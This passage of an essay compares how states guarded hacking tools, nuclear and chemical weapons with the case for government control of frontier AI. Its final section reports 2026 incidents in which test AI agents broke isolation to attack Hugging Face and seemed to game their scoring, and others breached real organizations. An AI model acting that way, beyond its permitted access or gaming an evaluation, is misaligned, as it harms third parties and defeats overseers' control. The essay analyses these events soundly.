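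Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, suggested that someone might have taken the tools from Martin's hoard, with or without his help. Another NSA insider, Nghia Pho, had also taken hacking tools home. Emptywheel's *On the Timing of the Nghia Hoang Pho Plea* (2017) points out that prosecutors treated Pho more leniently than Martin, whom they had charged with 20 counts. American officials reportedly believed that Russian hackers had copied files from Pho's home computer, but no public evidence links those files to the Shadow Brokers.

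Schneier also argued that the publisher was probably a state, because criminals would have used the tools to make money. He thought only Russia and China were both able to hack the NSA and willing to publish what they took, and that China was then trying to improve relations with Washington. This reasoning is weaker if the tools came from an insider, who would not have needed to hack the agency. In 2019 Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, told Abdollah and Tucker that "anything could be true".

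When an agency uses a tool, others may also be able to copy it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which other researchers had linked to China, was using versions of some of the NSA's tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

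On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, a program called WannaCry used it to spread around the world. It locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the organizations that run public hospitals, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. On the day of the attack, a British researcher found a way to stop it.

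The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Schneier notes that its makers wrote it after the Shadow Brokers had made the flaw public. The makers therefore did not need to break into the NSA, or even know who had.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to accounting software and spread within hours to multinational firms. It also demanded a ransom, but paying could not restore the files. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild almost its entire computer network. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

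The damage estimates are rough:

- NotPetya: more than $10 billion worldwide. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed this government figure to Wired in 2018. The losses Wired listed for four of the largest corporate victims add up to about $2 billion, so the total depends heavily on estimates for everyone else.
- WannaCry: up to $4 billion worldwide, according to Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, though other early estimates were in the hundreds of millions.
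- WannaCry in the English health service: £92 million, according to the British health department. Most of this was for computer work after the attack. A later study of hospital records found no increase in deaths.

EternalBlue caused only part of the harm these figures measure. NotPetya also spread by collecting passwords from infected computers, which let it reach machines that had Microsoft's patch. Many other victims had not installed the patch in the two or three months since its release. But WannaCry depended on EternalBlue to spread, so the NSA's loss of the tool made that attack far larger.

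### Which flaws to keep and which to report

When an American agency finds an unknown flaw in software, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own use. Several agencies make this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to the software's users. The Trump administration published the rules on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked their publication to concern about the hacking tools the government had lost. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* reports that the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NSA is also one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws.

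The rules favour telling a product's maker about a flaw unless there is an overriding reason not to. Each year, agencies must also reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. But the process can exclude a flaw if the government obtained it under an agreement that limits disclosure. This exception may cover some of the flaws the government buys from private companies.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him as saying that these flaws help the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." Former NSA employees told The Washington Post that EternalBlue had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. Reporting a flaw also does not make other governments give up the flaws they have found.

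Critics reply that when a government keeps a flaw secret, its own citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied about 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. The same year Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. They used publicly reported flaws, mostly in web browsers and phone software, which many people search for mistakes.

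Neither estimate covers what happened to EternalBlue, because the Shadow Brokers did not have to discover the flaw. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret also has to judge how likely it is to lose the tool, and it has an incentive to overrate its own security. If the NSA had reported this flaw when it first found it, Microsoft would have fixed it years before May 2017, and many more computers would have had the fix by then. The NSA would also have lost years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

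The public cannot check how well the process works. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. In an official report for the 2023 fiscal year, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws but did not say how many it had kept.

### The NSA's controls after Snowden

The NSA had tightened its security before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Between August 2012 and May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million documents, by the Defense Department's count. He gave many of them to journalists to expose the agency's surveillance. In June 2013 the NSA started work on the first of 40 measures to guard against insiders, and two years later it told Congress it had completed 34 of them.

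The Defense Department's inspector general then examined seven of the most important measures. The audit, which the National Security Archive has published, is dated 29 August 2016, about two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post. The auditors found that the NSA had carried out two measures effectively and two partly. It had not effectively carried out the other three: monitoring what users with special access did, reducing the number of those users, and reducing the number of people allowed to move data on portable drives.

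One of the two partly completed measures was a rule that nobody should enter a data centre alone, similar to the two-person rule that military units had long applied to nuclear weapons. But auditors who visited NSA sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina found unlocked racks of servers.

The NSA also kept poor records. Before Snowden's leak, it did not know how many users had special access or how many people could move data on portable drives. It later asked everyone who wanted permission to move data to apply. It had no support for its estimate of how many people could do so before, but it reported a reduction because fewer people applied than that estimate. The number of people with permission rose over the following year.

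FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA did reduce the number of system administrators. NSA officials said that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent and that no set of controls could remove it entirely. The auditors agreed on both points but thought that a proper plan would have achieved more. Martin's hoard supports the auditors' view, since it included material from as late as 2016. In July 2018 the NSA's inspector general still found portable drives that nobody had scanned for viruses and unfinished plans for two-person controls, according to a press report copied to the Interesting People mailing list.

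### Vault 7

The CIA also failed to learn enough from Snowden's leak. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The documents came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that built the tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft "the largest data loss in CIA history".

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the unit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how a dispute with a colleague led managers to move him to another branch in March 2016. The next month he gave himself back control of a project he had lost. Managers noticed, warned him and ordered his administrator rights removed, but he had secretly kept a way into one of the servers. On the evening of 20 April he copied the unit's archives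 and deleted hundreds of log files. He then sent the archives to WikiLeaks from home.

The CIA learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. Schulte's managers had caught him breaking the rules but did not know he had then stolen the files. The task force wrote that if he had given them to a foreign state and nobody had published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

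It found that the unit "had prioritized building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems". Users shared administrator passwords, old files stayed available indefinitely, and no effective controls stopped people from copying data to portable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were open to staff who did not need them. The unit also had no plan to limit the damage if its tools became public.

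The CIA did not monitor what users did on the network, so it could not tell how much Schulte had taken. Its estimate ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The network nevertheless met every CIA requirement in force at the time. No single officer was responsible for the security of all the agency's systems, and units that ran their own networks could largely decide how to police themselves.

One safeguard may have worked. The finished versions of the tools were in a better-protected folder. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of some tools when the folder held newer ones that were easier to use.

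Sources disagree about how much harm the leak did. The Justice Department says it cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put staff at risk, and a former senior CIA official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor". Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) calls the leaks largely inconsequential because most were manuals for old tools. But such manuals can still help a target recognize past attacks. Symantec used them in 2017 to connect the tools to hacking operations against at least 40 targets in 16 countries. The leak could therefore have badly harmed the CIA even though no public attack like WannaCry followed.

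In 2020 a jury convicted Schulte of lying to the FBI and contempt of court but could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him of the theft and leak in 2022. In February 2024 he received a 40-year sentence, which also covers crimes involving images of child sexual abuse. The public first saw parts of the task force's report in 2020, after prosecutors had used it as evidence in court. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a censored excerpt from the Justice Department and released it, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

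### Peter Williams and the private suppliers

Governments also buy hacking tools from companies, which must then guard the tools too. One supplier is Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025).

In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he took eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Trenchant meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams signed contracts with the broker, some of which provided for further payments for technical support. Prosecutors said the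 sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and that the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. The company put its loss at $35 million.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker, as CyberScoop reported, but neither measure could retrieve the tools.

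Williams's seniority made him hard to catch. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that he had overseen the company's own investigation into a suspected leak while he was selling the stolen tools. He had also dismissed a developer, who denied wrongdoing. A government that buys from such a company depends on managers like Williams to enforce security.

Private-sector employees were responsible for only some of these leaks. Snowden and Martin worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and Williams for a supplier, but Pho and Schulte were government employees. Using only government employees would not have stopped Schulte, though better monitoring of the CIA's network might have. With that monitoring, the agency would at least have known what he had taken.

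## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases. Where a case covers several events, the disclosure lag is for the event in brackets.

| Case | Immediate cause | Harm | Who revealed it | Disclosure lag | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Apparently a missing air filter | 64 to 68 recorded deaths | Émigré newspaper, Yeltsin, foreign scientists | 13 years | Anthrax production moved to Kazakhstan |
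| Biopreparat | Decision to break a treaty | An illegal arsenal; few known deaths | Defectors | About 20 years (1971 expansion) | Civilian sites converted, military ones still closed |
| US nuclear weapons accidents | Crashes, fires, handling errors | Crew deaths, scattered plutonium | The crashes themselves, then requests for records | Days (Thule) to 52 years (Goldsboro assessment) | End of airborne alert, safer designs |
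| False alarms | Test data, a faulty chip, reflected sunlight | No known deaths | Press, officials, declassified files | 1 day (November 1979) to 32 years (May 1980) | Separate test centre, new test message |
| Khan network | An insider who copied designs | Enrichment technology in Iran, North Korea and Libya | British and American intelligence | About 17 years (first deal with Iran) | Export controls, tighter army control |
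| US radiation exposure | Experiments, secret releases, bomb tests, unventilated mines | Several hundred miners' deaths, thousands of probable cancers | Activists, a reporter, an energy secretary | 36 years (Green Run) | Compensation, stricter research rules |
| Chinese laboratories and outbreaks | Live virus thought dead, expired disinfectant, withheld data | One death (2004), 10,528 positive tests (Lanzhou) | Patients, a surgeon, foreign researchers | 4 weeks (SARS, 2004) to 3 years (market data) | Online reporting, Biosecurity Law |
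| US anthrax laboratories | Probably an insider; failed sterilization | Five deaths in 2001, none from the later accidents | Victims, a customer, laboratory staff | 2 weeks (Atlanta, 2014) | Checks on staff suitability |
| NSA and CIA hacking tools | Insiders, perhaps carelessness | Billions of dollars in damage | The people who published the tools | No full account yet (NSA) | Published rules on software flaws |

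### How the truth came out

In most of these cases, someone outside the responsible body was the first to disclose what had happened. Exceptions include the crash at Thule, which the Pentagon soon admitted, and the anthrax accident in Atlanta, which CDC announced itself, but neither event would have been easy to hide.

It usually took more than one event to expose the most closely guarded secrets. A defector exposed Biopreparat, but Moscow admitted the programme only after the Soviet Union fell, and Meselson could not visit Sverdlovsk until then. Eileen Welsome identified the plutonium patients, and a new energy secretary then opened the files. Courts helped less. American downwinders lost their lawsuits and the Dutch case against Khan collapsed, though trials revealed part of the CIA's report on its stolen tools and some details of India's stray missile.

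The public also tended to learn of an event long before learning how dangerous it had been. People in Goldsboro knew about the crash in 1961 but did not find out until 2013 how close one of the bombs had come to exploding.

Open societies did not reliably disclose dangerous releases sooner than closed ones. The American government took longer to disclose the Green Run than Moscow took to admit either the explosion at Mayak or the Sverdlovsk leak. American officials were not always more honest at the start either, and gave false reassurances about fallout in Nevada and the Marshall Islands. The advantage of an open society came later, when citizens could demand records, sue and publish what they found. Russia's admission about Sverdlovsk depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union, and Russian officials have since gone back on it.

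Open and closed states have differed less in how quickly they disclosed recent laboratory accidents. The CDC went public six days after a scientist noticed live anthrax in Atlanta, and officials in Lanzhou did so four weeks after the first positive tests. These comparisons probably make closed states look quicker to disclose than they are, because accidents that are still secret can't be included.

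Some custodians could not disclose their lapses because they did not know about them. No inventory listed the smallpox vials in Bethesda, Dugway unknowingly shipped live anthrax for about a decade, and the CIA learned from WikiLeaks that its data had been stolen. Better records might have helped in those cases, but better disclosure laws would not have.

Reform came fastest when it required little sacrifice. NORAD changed its misleading test message soon after the false alarms of June 1980. Sandia's engineers worried about the warhead on one missile, but the Pentagon took sixteen years to remove that missile from bombers on alert, because doing so meant giving up some readiness.

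### Perrow, the high-reliability school and Sagan

Sociologists disagree about whether good management can prevent such failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, which means one fault sets off the next before anyone can step in.

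At about the same time, Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley began to study organizations that seemed to do dangerous work with fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicted. They started with air traffic control, an electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, according to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (2011). Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that this school thinks make an organization safe, including backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and learning from near misses.

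In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives, although the absence of any accidental detonation had seemed to favour the high-reliability school. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Limits of safety*, he gave three reasons for the close calls: backup devices can share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly from one part to another, and the people who should learn from accidents have their own interests to protect.

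La Porte replied in 1994 that the theories did not compete and that his Berkeley group's work followed on from Perrow's. Perrow disagreed and accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the organizations they studied. Bourrier points out that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group mostly watched and interviewed people during normal work. Both methods can mislead, because accident files are full of failures and the Berkeley group had picked its organizations because they seemed to succeed.

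Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that the two schools talked past each other, partly because neither separated reliability from safety. For example, a nuclear bomber force that always gets its armed aircraft into the air on time is very reliable, but its aircraft are also more likely to crash with a bomb on board.

Perrow's theory of accidents fits only some of the nine cases. It fits Goldsboro, where the bomber's breakup and the bomb's fall operated most of the safety devices in turn. It also fits the alarm of June 1980, when a message meant to check the warning system produced a false warning. But most of the laboratory accidents had simple causes, such as a missing filter or a method of killing germs that nobody had properly tested. The theory also does not cover deliberate acts, such as those of Khan, the CIA's Joshua Schulte, and the American officials who knowingly left uranium mines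 unventilated.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the high-reliability school, because officers compared separate sensors and rejected the warnings within minutes. The school's claims about learning fit the cases less well. Sandia's safety engineers never saw the Pentagon's long list of accidents, and the CIA unit that lost its tools had not learned enough from Edward Snowden's leak at the NSA. Sagan's point about self-interest has the widest support, because it applies to bombs, mines and computer networks.

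Supporters of the school could answer that these were never high-reliability organizations, just as they never counted NASA as one. That protects the theory but makes it less useful for predicting who will be safe. They have a stronger answer in Bourrier's account, in which such an organization exists only where society insists that it must not fail. A secret programme can escape that pressure because the public does not know about its failures.

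### What no accidental detonations can prove

The best argument for state custody is that no nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much such a record proves.

Suppose each of N independent trials carries the same small chance p of an accident. The chance of seeing no accidents is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if N trials have passed without an accident, the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is about 3/N. If p were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing an accident by now. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a given operation.

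For nuclear weapons, one trial can be one warhead in the stockpile for one year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the number of American warheads at the end of each fiscal year from 1962 to 2023. The figures add up to 1,001,362 warhead-years, so the upper limit on the risk is about three in a million per warhead per year. For the 3,748 warheads in the stockpile in September 2023, the total risk is at most 1.1% per year, or one accidental detonation every 89 years.

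A similar calculation is possible for the whole world. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of the Indian disarmament group CNDP, reproduces estimates for the five largest nuclear powers of the Cold War. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the global total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including retired ones.

| Record used | Warhead-years | Current warheads | Upper limit on yearly risk |
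|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1962–2023 | 1,001,362 | 3,748 | 1.1% |
| US, 1992–2023 | 232,243 | 3,748 | 4.8% |
| World, 1945–2006 | about 2.12 million | 12,187 | 1.7% |

These are upper limits. The true risk could be thousands of times lower, but we can't establish that from the record. The 1968 safety standard, as the National Security Archive summarizes it, is about 30,000 times stricter than anything the American record can confirm. Confirming that the standard is met would take about eight million years without an accidental detonation, with a stockpile of today's size.

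Even the limit of 1.1% is less reliable than it looks. Warheads are not independent trials, so a million warhead-years provide less evidence than a million separate trials would. One crash, at Palomares, involved four bombs, and a wiring fault can be present in every bomb of the same type. Scientists at Los Alamos also worried, in 1960 and again in 1975, that an accident with one weapon might set off others stored beside it (National Security Archive, 2022).

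The weapons also spent most of those years in storage without incident, which is little evidence of how safe a bomb is in a burning aircraft. An alternative is to count serious accidents. The official list has 32, but about half could not have caused a nuclear explosion. For the remaining 16, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 17% on the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident, so the record does not rule out a rate of one in six.

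The weapons have also changed, and much of the record comes from Cold War designs, some of which flew on airborne alert. The risk today is probably well below the 1.1% limit, but the reasons for thinking so come from engineering rather than the record. Counting only the years since 1992, after the bombers came off alert, makes the comparison fairer but raises the limit to 4.8% because there are fewer warhead-years. Hellman's model of nuclear war also assumes a constant yearly risk, though he acknowledges that the real risk has varied a great deal.

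The record was even weaker evidence in the mid-1970s, when officials cited it as a reason not to replace the whole stockpile. By the end of 1975, the American stockpile had accumulated about 396,000 warhead-years since 1962. That ruled out only a combined yearly risk above roughly one in five for the 27,519 warheads it then held.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when people use it in later decisions. It recommends using all the available information: "It is better to be candid than conservative". For nuclear weapons, that information would include Goldsboro, which should raise estimates of the risk in those years, and laboratory tests of newer safety devices, which should lower estimates of today's risk. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, counts thirteen well-documented close calls with accidental or unauthorized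 use, but expects the real number to be higher because governments have strong reasons to hide such incidents. Sandia's William Stevens wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Warheads that nobody stole

*Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that more than 125,000 nuclear warheads have been built since 1945. No complete warhead is known to have been stolen. Bennett also found no known case in which terrorists came close to using a nuclear weapon. This is an achievement, given how often other things in these cases went missing, though warheads are easier to track than germs or files.

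The evidence is weaker for Russia, which has published very little about its stockpile. In 1997 the retired general Alexander Lebed claimed that Russia could not account for many of its suitcase-sized bombs. Russian officials denied this, and no missing bomb has ever been found. Nuclear materials were less secure than finished weapons. In 1994 Czech police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that probably came from a Russian institute.

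The hardest test came in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Outside Russia, there were about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. Thousands of short-range weapons were more worrying, because they were smaller and easier to steal. The Russian military had brought these back to Russia by May 1992.

All three states agreed to give up the long-range warheads as well. Ukraine agreed last, in 1994, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American aid, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have* dates the end of the process to 1995 in Kazakhstan and 1996 in Belarus and Ukraine. The United States helped pay for secure railway wagons and containers under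 a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar started in 1991.

As far as anyone outside Russia knows, no warhead went missing on the way. The operation succeeded during an economic collapse, when many officers were barely paid, so state custody can survive the failure of the state. It helped that the Russian military kept control of the weapons throughout and that Washington and Moscow wanted the same result. But Ukraine suffered for that result when Russia, despite its assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

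### The American chemical weapons record

The United States has also destroyed its entire declared chemical arsenal, which held nearly 28,000 tonnes of agents, including mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. The Army began full-scale destruction in 1990 and finished on 7 July 2023 at a depot in Kentucky, where international inspectors checked the work. No one living near the plants is known to have died from these agents.

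The work ran more than ten years past the treaty's extended deadline of 2012. Some of the delay came because residents feared the smoke from incinerators. In Kentucky and Colorado they persuaded Congress to look for alternatives, and the plants there neutralized most of the agents with chemicals instead. This was slow and expensive, but the Army had to explain its plans to the people who would bear the risk.

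The Army had behaved very differently in 1968. On 13 March an Air Force jet sprayed VX over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah during a test. Within days, about 6,000 sheep were dead or dying in and around Skull Valley, some nearly 30 miles away. The Army at first denied that its tests were to blame. About a week after the test, Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document that described it. The Army paid the ranchers about $377,000 but did not accept responsibility. In 1998 the Salt Lake Tribune reported that a 1970 Army study had traced the deaths to nerve agent.

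In 1968 almost everyone who could have checked the Army's account of the sheep deaths worked for the military. Public anger over the deaths helped persuade Congress to restrict open-air tests in 1969. By the time the Army began destroying its stockpile, it faced deadlines, public hearings and, later, foreign inspectors.

Inspectors can confirm the destruction only of weapons they know about. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

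## How the weapons record is used in the debate over government control of AI

People debating whether governments should control frontier AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the history of these weapons the most. Other writers argue mainly from the legitimacy of governments, the untrustworthiness of AI companies' owners or the dangers of concentrated power. They tend to assume that states are good or bad custodians without examining the states' record.

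### The case for state control

In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the government would not have to own them.

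He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He argued that private companies could not keep out Chinese spies, because that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centres. He expected commercial rivalry to tempt them to neglect safety. He also thought that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

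Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would handle AI safety competently. He recalled that American officials were slow to take the atomic bomb seriously and at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. He also pointed out that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the leaders of an AI project.

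In December 2026 his deadline had not yet passed, but part of his forecast had nearly come true. He had suggested that AI hacking critical systems on its own might be one of the first events to frighten Washington. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the companies had not merged, and President Trump had left them in control of their models.

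The philosopher William MacAskill makes an argument based on legitimacy in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. By default, he writes, the board of the first AGI project would have the final say over how its AI behaves. If that AI improved quickly enough, the project could become able to dominate every country, and its board would in effect be a world government. Company boards were not designed to hold political power and have never been tested with it. MacAskill also expects that a government would hastily take over a private project anyway.

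MacAskill would therefore prefer a project led by several democracies, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The democracies would agree to renegotiate the project's rules after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. He says the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, but he doesn't claim they are best overall.

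Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to seize AI companies. Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control in his column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he republished it three days later as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, with a preface saying the owners should get nothing. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

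Much of Ackerman's argument is about the people in charge. He recalls that OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". He also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is a harsh reading because a threshold for blocking a model need not excuse smaller harms.

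### Doubts about a single project, and the middle position

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude against centralizing. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but it might lead China to speed up. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more serious attacks. They could not tell how these effects would balance out.

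Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, so its leaders could more easily build models that were secretly loyal to them. The founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Hadshar and Davidson therefore guessed that centralizing was "probably net bad", and said readers should not be very confident that it would be good.

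Adam Thierer opposes government control more firmly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that the industry would stagnate without competition. He draws mainly on the history of information and communications technology. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

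Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. The soft version has had support from different sides. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock, according to LatestLY's *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'* (2026). David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that government-controlled AI would become a tool for censorship and surveillance. But Thierer cites reports that senior Trump officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits.

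Other versions of the middle position concern control rather than money. Aschenbrenner offers one in his comparison with Boeing, and Hadshar and Davidson mention one with less government control, in which the government provides or requires strong security while several companies keep competing.

### What each side would have to concede

Aschenbrenner, Hadshar and Davidson all assume that the government can offer the best security. The weapons cases only partly support this. No complete nuclear warhead is known to have been stolen, but insiders who had passed government checks took secrets from Los Alamos, the NSA and the CIA. Aschenbrenner could answer that his plan includes constant monitoring, which the CIA's hacking unit did not have, but he would have to concede that a government can run a secret project for years without such monitoring. That concession would help Hadshar and Davidson,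 because it reduces the security benefit they grant to a single project.

Alliances also carry risks that neither Aschenbrenner nor MacAskill discusses. Aschenbrenner's model for cooperation among democracies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, whom the British had cleared, joined the Manhattan Project after that agreement. Abdul Qadeer Khan took his designs from Urenco, another joint project of democracies.

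MacAskill would have to concede that a legitimate government is not always honest or careful. The US Atomic Energy Commission answered to elected leaders, yet it falsely reassured people living downwind of its bomb tests. MacAskill himself notes that a government can monitor a private AI company and seize it if necessary, while only other countries can restrain a government project in a comparable way. The American downwinders faced a similar lack of recourse when their lawsuits against the government failed.

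The weapons record is a bigger problem for Ackerman's case for confiscating AI models than for the others in this debate. If AI is a weapon of mass destruction, the obvious comparison is with the states that have held such weapons, and some of them harmed their own citizens and lied about it. He also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", but confiscation could give the models to that same state. He may be right to distrust the models' current owners, but that isn't evidence that officials would do better.

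Some of the record also weakens the sceptics' case. No state is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion, and Russia brought the Soviet weapons back to its territory during an economic collapse. Private companies sold Khan parts for his centrifuges, and a manager at another company sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. Thierer's case against government control would be stronger if he explained why AI companies would be more careful.

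American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for eighty years without using them to seize power, and Aschenbrenner makes the same point about the armed forces in general. This record only partly eases Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a coup, because advanced AI, unlike a bomb, might be able to run a country.

The uranium mines are a reason for caution about soft nationalization. The US Atomic Energy Commission needed the ore for bombs and never made the private mines install ventilation. A government that owned half of the AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would lose money from any safety rule that reduced their profits.

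### The companies' own record in 2026

The choice is between governments and the companies that hold the models now, and the companies have also lost control of their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, the AI evaluation organization METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

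Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI found out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

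| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's technical report on 26 August | 3 days for the victim, about 6 weeks for OpenAI's report |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | Up to about 4 months |
| Anthropic agents submit visa applications | May to August | By 17 October, in the press | Roughly 2 to 5 months |

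These delays are shorter than the 13 years Moscow took to admit the Sverdlovsk leak or the 36 years before the Green Run became public, but the incidents happened in 2026, so any that are already known must have come out within months. A 2026 break-in that a company kept secret for ten years would not enter the record until 2036.

Government failures also seem to come to light quickly if we count only those that became public within a year. Those delays range from two days for India's stray missile to about four months for the Lanzhou leak, which is similar to the range for AI companies. This count excludes the longest government delays, and nobody yet knows whether AI companies have had any that long.

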